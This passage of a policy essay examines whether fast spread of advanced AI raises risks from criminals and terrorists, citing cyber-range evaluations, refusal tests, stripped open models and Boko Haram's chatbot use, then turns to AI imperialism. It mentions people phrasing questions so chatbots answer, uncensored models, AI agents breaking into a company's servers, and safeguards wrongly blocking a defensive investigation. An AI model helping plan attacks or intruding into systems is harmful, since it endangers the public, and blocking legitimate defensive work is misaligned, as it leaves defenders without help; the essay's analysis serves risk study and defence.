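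Few groups have tried elaborate attacks. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, terrorists have historically preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. A group that finds one step of an elaborate plan too hard usually has a simpler way to kill people, so AI would have to make the elaborate plan much easier before it became the obvious choice.

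That history is only partly reassuring. CTC Sentinel (2026) examines the lessons of decades of hype about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but also notes that senior American officials discounted al-Qaeda before September 2001, despite a stream of warnings, because they were preoccupied with hostile states. Groups as rich and determined as Aum are rare, but one is enough, and such a group would gain more from a strong model than almost any other actor because it has already completed the steps that AI cannot.

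### Attacks on computer networks

A hacker needs no laboratory or ingredients and little hands-on skill, and the only material cost is computing time. A model can also do much of the work itself. It can run an attack program, read the error message and try again within seconds, while a novice growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much of an attack a model can complete alone. It used "The Last Ones", the 32-step exercise on a simulated corporate network on which it later tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the model finished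 it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", an exercise built around the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The more important limitation, besides the lack of defenders, is that the model started inside a small, vulnerable network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first.

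In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the other. A result of 12 out of 12 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but that would be enough for an attacker. The median successful run with the newer model cost $168.

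This removes one objection to the April result, that the model had only found a path somebody had left for it, but the others remain. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error started them further inside the network than the researchers intended (though without login details), and nobody was trying to stop them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

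Such organisations may not be hard to break into. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in internet-facing software, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a weakness in a remote-access service. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* points out that AI makes it quicker and cheaper to look for these openings. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen since September 2026 exploited old weaknesses.

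Staying unnoticed looks harder for AI than breaking in. The security company Horizon3 planted decoys, such as files of fake login details that raise an alarm when somebody opens them. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, 21 AI models fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, found that all ten models it tested broke into its system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. Both companies sell security services, so they have a reason to publicise weaknesses that defenders can exploit. Both studies predate the public release of GPT-6 Astra, and developers could train a model to be better at recognising decoys.

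An attacker who has done all this controls a network but is still some way from causing serious harm. A gang that wants a ransom must collect it without revealing who it is. A terrorist who wants to cut off power or close a hospital must find a power company or hospital where losing the computers endangers people and staff cannot restore them quickly. AI can help find such a target, but it cannot create these weaknesses in a well-prepared hospital.

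### Controls on DNA, laboratories, chemicals and payments

Several of the remaining steps can be controlled because they involve an identifiable seller who can refuse a suspicious buyer. These controls can block rogue actors without denying anyone access to AI, and they keep working after a developer has published a model's weights.

DNA made to order is the clearest example. A company that receives an order can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many of the largest companies do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

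The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that the American frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. It wants customer verification, up-to-date lists of dangerous sequences, mandatory reporting and checks that can detect an order split into parts. Britain's October 2024 guidance was also voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on suppliers.

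While screening is voluntary, a dishonest customer can look for a company that doesn't check DNA orders, even if companies with 90% of sales check every one. Under a binding rule, that customer could still turn to a supplier abroad or a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. How well screening works would then depend on how many countries adopt similar rules, as export controls on chips depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan.

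AI also makes screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) showed that AI design tools could alter harmful proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. After suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore remain useful if someone keeps updating the software, but a company that screens with old software may offer little protection.

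Laboratory services deserve similar attention because they can replace the skill that the novices lacked. In a "cloud laboratory", machines carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. An article from Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, lists these laboratories as a possible future concern. For now, they are a promising place to check for misuse, because the operator knows the customer and can see the whole experiment, while a DNA supplier sees only one ingredient. But rules written for DNA sellers do not automatically cover companies that run experiments, and customer checks at cloud laboratories seem to depend mostly on the operators' own policies.

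Governments have had longer to write rules for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to make chemical weapons a crime at home and to declare industrial work with listed chemicals. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the subway attack. In the European Union, sellers may not supply certain ingredients for explosives to members of the public who lack a licence, and must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. American sites that held dangerous chemicals had to meet federal security standards until July 2023, when Congress let the programme lapse. Congress had not revived it more than two years later.

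These controls are less selective than DNA screening because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. Aum bought supplies through companies it owned, so a seller who checked only that the buyer was a business would have approved the sale. AI may make such deception easier. Time's *Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* argues that advanced AI can help people get around export controls and avoid being traced. Sellers who rely on paperwork will therefore need another way to confirm a customer's identity, such as calling the institution the customer claims to work for. The article also warns that safety systems designed to detect only the worst biological threats will miss the chemical or explosive plots that may come first.

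Payment checks work best against criminals who want money. A gang that extorts cryptocurrency usually has to exchange it for ordinary money, and governments can require exchanges to identify their customers or impose sanctions on those that refuse. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments fell by about 35% in 2024, to roughly $814 million, as police shut down gangs and more victims refused to pay. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. These measures would do little against a terrorist who isn't after money and whose spending, a few hundred dollars on computing time, looks like any other customer's.

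The best remaining way to hinder such an attacker is to protect the target, which is up to the target's owner. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised taking services off the internet if they do not need to be there, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and isolating old systems that nobody can repair. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. A hospital, for example, can usually disconnect a fifteen-year-old scanner even if it cannot update it.

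## Why fast spread raises the chance of serious harm by criminals and terrorists

Disconnecting old equipment and testing backups takes time, as nearly every defence does. The argument that fast spread is dangerous turns on how much time defenders get:

1. Some AI capabilities make grave harm easier to cause.
2. A few people want to cause it, or would risk causing it for money.
3. Wider access gives these capabilities to more of those people.
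4. Fast spread does this before defences are ready.
5. So fast spread raises the chance of serious harm.

Toner thinks something close to the first four steps is right. She disagrees with people who conclude from them that the only answer is to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. The conclusion above is more modest, and a person could accept it and still favour fast spread for its benefits.

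The argument depends most on its fourth premise. A capability that gets cheaper every year will eventually reach almost anyone who wants it. Slowing its spread then does little to change who ends up with it, but can leave everyone else better protected by that time.

"Serious harm" also needs a threshold. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, studies how such an event might come about. Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. A computer attack that injures nobody can therefore count as major if it does enough damage.

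### How far AI makes grave harm easier

Premise 1 is well supported for attacks on computer networks, but much less so for an untrained person working alone in a laboratory. According to Anadolu Agency, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk likewise consider cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk and think current models are still of limited help with biological and chemical weapons.

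Attack plans are easy to get from a chatbot. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. These included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid, according to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. But attackers need more than a plan, and the other things they need are often harder to get.

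Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 AI models. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The standard was strict, because a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, even if it refused every other request. The test measured whether a model gave the user what they asked for, not whether the user could act on it.

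### What criminals and terrorists already do with AI

Criminals are the best-documented group, because developers publish reports on the accounts they ban. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, summarises several of these reports from 2026. In May, Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets at once through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that they had built the exploit with AI. In June, Anthropic documented growing use of its models to write malicious software and steal login details and data. In July, OpenAI disrupted a Cambodian network that had used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

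Most of this falls far below the Belfer Center's threshold. The campaign Google described might have been the exception, since one flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations. The attackers presumably wanted money, but a gang that locks a hospital's computers can kill patients without meaning to.

The fullest account of a terrorist group using AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of its two main factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her the group had used AI since 2023. Its uses included operating captured weapons, making bombs deadlier, studying failed attacks and avoiding detection, according to an extract of her article in Homeland Security Newswire. Former members also said AI had been important in teaching them to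 arm drones. When trenches around army bases stopped the group's attacks, commanders asked AI how to jump motorcycles across them.

These interviews are good evidence that Boko Haram used AI and that its members found it useful, but weaker evidence of how many more people the group killed as a result. Former fighters may exaggerate or misremember, and a group that had been fighting for over a decade already knew a lot about bombs. Juelich writes that these uses have not reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI developers and security services warn about.

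By July 2026, a broader count by Tech Against Terrorism had identified 30 cases in which AI assisted a terrorist plot, with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. Investigators say a member of the cell had used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives. The 30 cases average little more than two deaths each, and nobody knows how many of those people would have died without AI, since plotters can also learn from sources such as YouTube.

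In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis for the Washington research centre CSIS, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make less capable attackers only modestly more competent, without a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because they panic, make basic mistakes or cannot organise the logistics, and a chatbot helps little with any of that. The Boko Haram evidence fits this forecast fairly well, though it suggests that an experienced organisation can gain too, perhaps more than a beginner, because it has people who can try out the advice.

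#### Hosted models and stripped models

This evidence supports premise 2, but premise 3 needs more care. Boko Haram's members used the leading companies' products, and according to RUSI most documented criminal use has also involved closed models. So the evidence so far mainly shows that hosted services fail to exclude dangerous customers, and it does not yet show that publishing weights has given AI to criminals or terrorists who would otherwise have had none.

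Tech Against Terrorism found that models with their refusals removed failed its test every time. One of Meta's open models scored 97 out of 100 before the removal and about 3 afterwards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using such models. But this is only limited reassurance, because nobody can see how a terrorist uses a model on a laptop. Misuse is easier to detect when a model runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts.

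Stripped models are easy to find. In September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored. Stripped copies of popular open models usually appear within three days of release. But the best open models are expensive to run privately. RUSI estimates that the hardware for one released in July 2026 costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or at least £31,000 a month to rent. Even a poor group can therefore get a weak model for free, but it takes a rich one to run a strong model that no developer supervises.

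It is also cheaper to use one of the many companies that host open models and sell access to them. RUSI reviewed the published documents of five such companies and found none that described a compulsory safety filter on every request and answer. A customer can therefore look for a host that doesn't check.

Premise 3 is still plausible, but mostly as a claim about the future. At present, rogue actors can use many hosted models by disguising what they want. As safeguards on the best hosted models improve, rogue actors will have more reason to use open models instead. Casper says that a developer who combines all the known safeguards can make a closed model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse. If he is right, the spread of equally capable open models will matter more in a few years than it has so far.

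### Whether rogue actors adopt AI faster than firms

Criminals can ignore most of what slows a bank's adoption of a new model. The bank has to consult its lawyers, protect its customers' data, satisfy a regulator and connect the model to software that may be decades old.

Boko Haram started using AI in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to ADF Magazine, foreign trainers from the Islamic State supplied the group with laptops, encrypted internet connections and online accounts, and taught members to phrase questions so that chatbots would answer them. A group without this help might have taken much longer.

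Secrecy also causes delays that lawful firms do not face. A terrorist group cannot advertise for engineers, and any recruit might be an informer. Subrahmanian notes that terrorist groups often lack technical expertise, discipline and specialised staff even compared with organised criminals. But Broekaret and Clarke argue in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that tools which make planning easier are especially useful to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both are so decentralised. A lone sympathiser who uses a chatbot needs less contact with the organisation, which gives the police fewer chances to notice him.

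Rogue actors therefore seem able to start using a model as soon as they get it, but they still need time to become good at anything difficult. It seems safest to assume that misuse for cyber attacks can begin almost as soon as a capability becomes available, while biological weapons may still require years of practical work.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and when that capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by holding back a model for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because people see the capability coming sooner, and it doesn't deny anyone access. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun by the time developers were reporting that their systems were close to doing so.

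Many of the useful defences have little to do with AI. Her examples for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and a universal flu vaccine. Her examples for computer networks include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She presents these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

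The buffer can also end without warning. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and no developer's caution would help then. Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail if progress is very fast or if several dangers arrive at once.

Toner is mainly concerned with how much time is available, while Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out how to use it. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, reducing the damage from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They compare it to adapting to climate change, as distinct from cutting emissions.

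| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Examples for attacks on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | International agreements on prosecution, better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Initial harm | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Wider effects | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation |

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success does. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence lowers the success rate, and remedy lowers the severity. For example, a country that can restore its electricity within hours is a good deal safer even if it cannot keep every intruder out.

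### When the same tools help defenders more

Wide access gives a capability to defenders as well as attackers, so premise 4 could be false if defenders gain more from it. That depends on how hard it is to turn knowledge of a weakness into protection.

Software favours defenders in several ways. Once a program's maintainers know of a flaw, they can write one repair and send it to every user at almost no cost. Attackers can no longer use the flaw once everyone has installed the repair. If a program contains few enough serious flaws, its maintainers may eventually find most of them.

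The difficulty is getting everyone to install the repair. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals and 95% of them install it within a week. An attacker who can easily scan all 1,000 still has 50 to choose from. Fast-spreading AI shortens how long the slowest hospitals can safely put off an update.

Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer, even when scientists know what to do. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Regulators first authorised it that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and many poorer countries waited much longer for doses. A model that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. AI might shorten the rest by improving trials or factories, but people still have to make the doses and inject them.

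Biological defence has one advantage, because people who are immune help protect those who are not. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of people are immune. For R = 3, that is about two-thirds. A hospital that has not repaired its software gets no such protection from its neighbours against an attacker who targets it directly. But a country only gets this benefit after making and distributing a vaccine, and a dangerous pathogen could spread around the world first.

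Governments can also use AI to find plotters. Subrahmanian lists uses such as spotting suspicious purchases and translating intercepted calls. But he warns that terrorism is so rare that predictive systems will also flag innocent people, and that governments could use the same systems for political surveillance.

Early access to AI seems likely to help software defenders a great deal, provided they can distribute repairs quickly. Against biological attacks, the more dependable defences are those that countries can prepare before they know which pathogen will appear. Fast spread is therefore more worrying in biology than in software once a capability exists, even though current evidence of what AI adds is weaker in biology.

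### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose 200 people or groups worldwide are willing to attempt a certain kind of serious attack, and would be capable of it if they had a certain AI capability. Each has a 1% chance of trying in any year, and 5% of attempts succeed. Defences that stop such attacks are ready three years after the capability first appears.

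The expected number of successful attacks in a year of exposure is 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the capability reaches these actors L years after it first appears and defences are ready after D years, the world is exposed for D − L years. Treating attacks as independent, the chance of at least one success in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−0.1 × (D − L)).

With a lag of four months, the exposure lasts two years and eight months, and P is about 23%. With a lag of two years, it lasts one year, and P is about 9.5%.

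| Change to the example | 4-month lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 9.5% |
| 20 actors instead of 200 | 2.6% | 1% |
| 2,000 actors instead of 200 | 93% | 63% |
| 10% of attempts succeed instead of 5% | 41% | 18% |
| Defences ready after 2 years | 15% | 0% |
| Defences ready after 10 years | 62% | 55% |
| Defenders start work only when the capability spreads | 26% | 26% |

The formula multiplies the number of actors, how often they try and how often they succeed, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. People know least about these three inputs. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the number of capable and willing actors is nearer 20 or 2,000, and that uncertainty changes the answer far more than the choice between the two lags does. But the lag can still be the most important thing to argue about, because it is what a policy on spread mostly controls.

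In the row with ten-year defences, the extra twenty months of delay prevent about 0.17 expected successes, the same as in the original example. But they remove a much smaller share of the total danger, because eight years of exposure remain. Delay comes closest to solving the problem when defences will arrive soon, as they often do for software. When no defence is in sight, delay only postpones most of the harm, though postponement is still worth something.

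The last row assumes that defenders do nothing until attackers have the capability and then need three years. The chance of a successful attack during the exposed period is 26% however long the lag, so the delay only moves that period later. If defenders use the two-year delay to complete only one year's worth of work, the world is exposed for two years and the chance falls to 18%. A government that restricts a model but doesn't fund hospitals and vaccine makers therefore wastes most of the delay.

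The model leaves out several factors. Attempts may come in waves, because one success inspires imitators. AI models keep improving, so the success rate could rise during the exposed period. Defences rarely arrive on a single day or stop every attack. The formula also doesn't measure severity, so an attack that kills 60 people counts the same as one that kills 60,000.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of catastrophic AI risk cannot even list all the events to which they should assign probabilities. People tend to assume that future disasters will be of kinds they have already seen. A calculation about one familiar kind of attack leaves out any that nobody has thought of. The calculation helps show which disagreements matter, but it would be a mistake to treat 23% as a forecast.

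### Objections and replies

#### Few terrorists want mass casualties

Subrahmanian observes that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological weapons that could kill on a huge scale. Even groups that kill many civilians usually want a political or symbolic effect, and the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. No attack in the 25 years since 11 September 2001 has been as large, which a RUSI essay calls a mystery.

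This is a good reason to use small numbers for premise 2, and the example above already assumes only two attempts a year worldwide. But Subrahmanian makes an important exception for cults and nihilistic individuals, who may want destruction for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category for violent extremists who hope to bring about society's collapse.

Past behaviour may also understate what people would do if it were easier. Some groups probably never tried to build a biological weapon because they expected to fail. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI has stayed conventional. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since a group can consider a weapon without trying to build one.

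The objection does not apply to extortion, because a criminal gang can cause a billion dollars of damage while hoping that nobody gets hurt.

#### Simple weapons are good enough

Europol's yearly report on terrorism in the European Union, *EU TE-SAT 2026*, finds that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. Attackers who can drive a lorry into a crowd have no obvious need for weapons made in a laboratory. Analysts at the Combating Terrorism Center say that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools, and complain that many of the AI threats people anticipate are still hypothetical and based on speculative worst cases.

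One reply is that AI can make simple weapons more harmful. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), developers should treat help with conventional attacks as seriously as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Boko Haram's experience supports this. But the reply shifts the argument from a small chance of catastrophe to a steady number of additional deaths. Restricting the most capable models would prevent few of those deaths if ordinary chatbots can already contribute to them.

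Terrorists tend to prefer simple, familiar methods, but advanced technologies can become simple to use. The Combating Terrorism Center traces modern terrorism partly to the invention in 1867 of dynamite, then an advanced product of industrial chemistry. Terrorists adopted it when it was cheap, dependable and easy to use. Fast spread gives AI capabilities the same qualities. Terrorists' conservatism is therefore a reason to expect them to adopt new methods late, which may provide a useful buffer, but it is weak evidence that they will never adopt them.

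#### Openness speeds up defence

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix flaws. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees that publishing a model increases transparency and lets many outsiders test it, but warns that doing so also brings risks.

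The companies had an example from that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models to investigate, but the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. Defenders may not have time to apply for special access during an emergency.

We can judge this objection using the worked example. Suppose that publishing a model shortens the lag from two years to four months. Publication would then have to bring defences forward by at least twenty months, from three years to sixteen months, to keep the chance of a successful attack from rising. This is conceivable for software, especially if publication lets thousands of maintainers who would never have received restricted access repair their own programs. It seems unlikely for pathogens, because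 lack of access to a model is rarely what delays a vaccine.

Some of the signatories also sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, though this doesn't make them wrong. Their example shows that defenders need models that won't refuse their requests, but not that attackers must get the same models at the same time.

### What Casper and colleagues predict

The Belfer Center paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. In an interview with Harvard Gazette, Casper explains the expectations behind them. He thinks such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, and that trends suggest a credible risk "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more confident about cyber attacks than about biological or chemical ones, on which there is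 less open research. He also expects that such an attack will happen eventually, but this prediction can't be disproved because it has no deadline.

The prediction about the type of model is more useful because it would be proved wrong if the first major attack used a well-protected hosted model. It also differs from the pattern so far, in which criminals have mostly used closed models. But it will be hard to test fairly. A company can search its records for an attacker's conversations, but an attacker who ran an open model privately may leave no evidence, so investigators could miss the cases that support Casper's prediction. The predictions also cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a conventional bombing planned with a chatbot would not count for or against them, however large it was. The Delhi bombing was conventional and, as reported, also fell below the threshold of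 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Casper's most specific forecast is that an open-weight model might match the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He assumes that open models stay about six months behind, which agrees with several of the measured lags. Whether an open model has caught up will depend on the test used, as those lags did. Even an open model that equalled GPT-5.6 Sol might fail against a well-defended network, because Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy exercise.

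## AI imperialism, and why fast spread makes it less likely

An open model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol would be useful to criminals, but also to the banks, ministries and armies of countries that train no frontier models. These countries also have reason to fear that a foreign government or company with much better AI will use it to dominate everyone else. Although the fast spread of advanced AI helps criminals, it might also protect these countries from such domination.

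### What counts as AI imperialism

A state or firm practices AI imperialism when it uses its lead in AI to gain lasting control of other societies without their consent. The definition includes firms because they have gained such control before through other advantages. The East India Company, for example, governed much of India until 1858.

Writers disagree about what the term means. Sridevan (2025), in *Yin and Yang of AI Imperialism*, applies it to the contest for primacy between the United States and China, whether or not anyone ends up under foreign control. Prothom Alo's *এআই সাম্রাজ্য* ("AI empire") comes closer to the definition above. It describes an empire as authority over large territories and populations without their direct consent, and suggests that future historians may see both countries as such empires.

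The literature on "digital colonialism" is larger. Michael Kwet argued in 2019 that American companies dominate the Global South by owning its software, hardware and network connections. That same year, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias used the term "data colonialism" for the way companies appropriate people's lives as data. Their *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026) applies this history of extraction and corporate power to AI. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) uses "AI colonialism" for an economic pattern in which rich countries collect the profits while data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines earn as little as $1.50 an hour. In Mahale's interview with her, *How the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*, the journalist Karen Hao focuses on the industry's use of natural resources. Chinmayi Arun, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024),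 prefers the term "corporate imperialism".

The vocabulary is also used for political attacks. *Rise of new form of 'digital colonialism' in AI era*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, accuses "a small number of Western countries" of digital colonialism.

Exploitation of this kind can be serious without amounting to control. A company that underpays Kenyan data workers may have no say in how Kenya is governed. Exploitation and control also need different remedies. Better labour law would help those workers, while faster access to frontier models might not.

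Market dominance is also different from AI imperialism. A company with 90% of a market can overcharge its customers, but their governments can still tax, regulate or ban it. Countries often depend on foreign suppliers, for example for aircraft or insulin, and this is usually harmless. Dependence becomes control when the supplier can make the buyer do things it would otherwise refuse, and the buyer cannot leave without intolerable harm.

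A coup differs from AI imperialism because the people who seize power rule their own society. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, that exclusive access to advanced AI could "supercharge" traditional coups. A coup in the leading country could still lead to AI imperialism, because whoever took over might want to dominate other countries.

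### Three test cases

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into what is now Tokyo Bay. He demanded that Japan, which had restricted foreign contact for over two centuries, open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet in early 1854 and got a treaty. Under further treaties in 1858, Westerners in Japan answered to their own consuls' courts, and Japan could no longer set its own tariffs. Japan's government did not freely consent to these treaties, because it signed them under threat of force.

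The case narrowly meets the definition if we substitute steam for AI. Foreign powers controlled Japan's trade policy and part of its justice system for decades, although no American governed the country. The foreign courts lasted until 1899 and the limits on tariffs until 1911. By then Japan had bought foreign ships, hired foreign engineers, built its own industry and defeated Russia in a war.

China also bought modern warships, including German-built battleships, but still lost a war to Japan in 1895. Britain and the United States kept their special courts in China until 1943. China and Japan both had access to the technology, but Japan's government did much more with it. The spread of steam and steel ended Japan's subordination, but it also helped Japan subordinate Korea. Japan used warships to force a similar treaty on Korea in 1876 and annexed the country in 1910.

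Suppose a country's ministries and firms all use one American developer's hosted models, but could switch to another supplier within three months at modest cost. This is ordinary dependence, because the developer can overcharge them only by roughly the cost of switching before they leave. If switching took five years and the developer's government began to make access conditional on the country's foreign policy, it would start to look like imperialism. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on how good the alternatives are and how quickly they can be ready.

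The third case is the directive of June 2026, which barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models and led the company to shut them off for everyone. This was not AI imperialism, because the US government demanded nothing from other societies in return for access and lifted the controls after 18 days. But a future government could use the same power to make demands.

People abroad seem to have taken it that way. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, draws partly on a workshop held five days after the directive. It finds that the international reaction was mainly about an American "kill switch", although the incident had also highlighted potentially dangerous capabilities. In many of the countries concerned, AI discussions were already about dependence and subordination, and cyber attacks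 or biological weapons seemed remote by comparison. The memo records a group of experts' early impressions, so it is weak evidence of what the public or governments thought later.

Leicht described the stronger version of this power in *The Awareness Gap*. He wrote that if much of the world came to run on American-hosted models, the United States could "exact enormous control by attaching continued access to conditions". He thought the Trump administration was not inclined to restrict access in that way "just yet".

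### The argument and its first premise

The argument that fast spread protects against AI imperialism has four premises:

1. Lasting control of other societies needs a large and lasting gap in power.
2. AI could create such a gap if it makes economies grow fast and followers lag behind.
3. Fast spread shortens the lag.
4. Followers can turn access to AI into economic and military strength.
5. So fast spread makes AI imperialism less likely.

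Premise 1 is plausible because control is hard to maintain when the other side can resist. Prothom Alo's essay argues that empires mostly fail when holding distant territory exhausts their money, their people's consent or their elites' loyalty. A bigger gap in power makes obedience easier to enforce.

A large gap is not enough to produce imperialism. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, yet the United States does not govern Britain. A large gap may not always be necessary either. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) discusses the work of Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how states use corporate infrastructure and supply chains as weapons. A state that controls something others cannot do without can coerce countries nearly as rich as itself. Premise 1 therefore fits conquest and threats of force better than control through a single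 essential service, which depends on the lack of a substitute.

### How a lag becomes a gap in power

Suppose the leader's output doubles every T years, so that Y(t) = Y0 × 2^(t/T). A follower of the same original size goes through the same growth L years later, so its output is Y(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives the gap:

ratio = 2^(L/T).

If the two countries started at different sizes, that original ratio multiplies the result. The table applies the formula to several growth rates.

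| Annual growth | 4-month lag | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 18% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 100% (T = 1 year) | 1.26 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

At growth rates typical of rich countries, a country five years behind the leader is only about 14% poorer. If output doubled every year, the same lag would leave the leader's economy 32 times as large. The argument about AI imperialism therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up growth. At 5% a year, even a ten-year lag produces a smaller gap than many that already exist between countries at peace.

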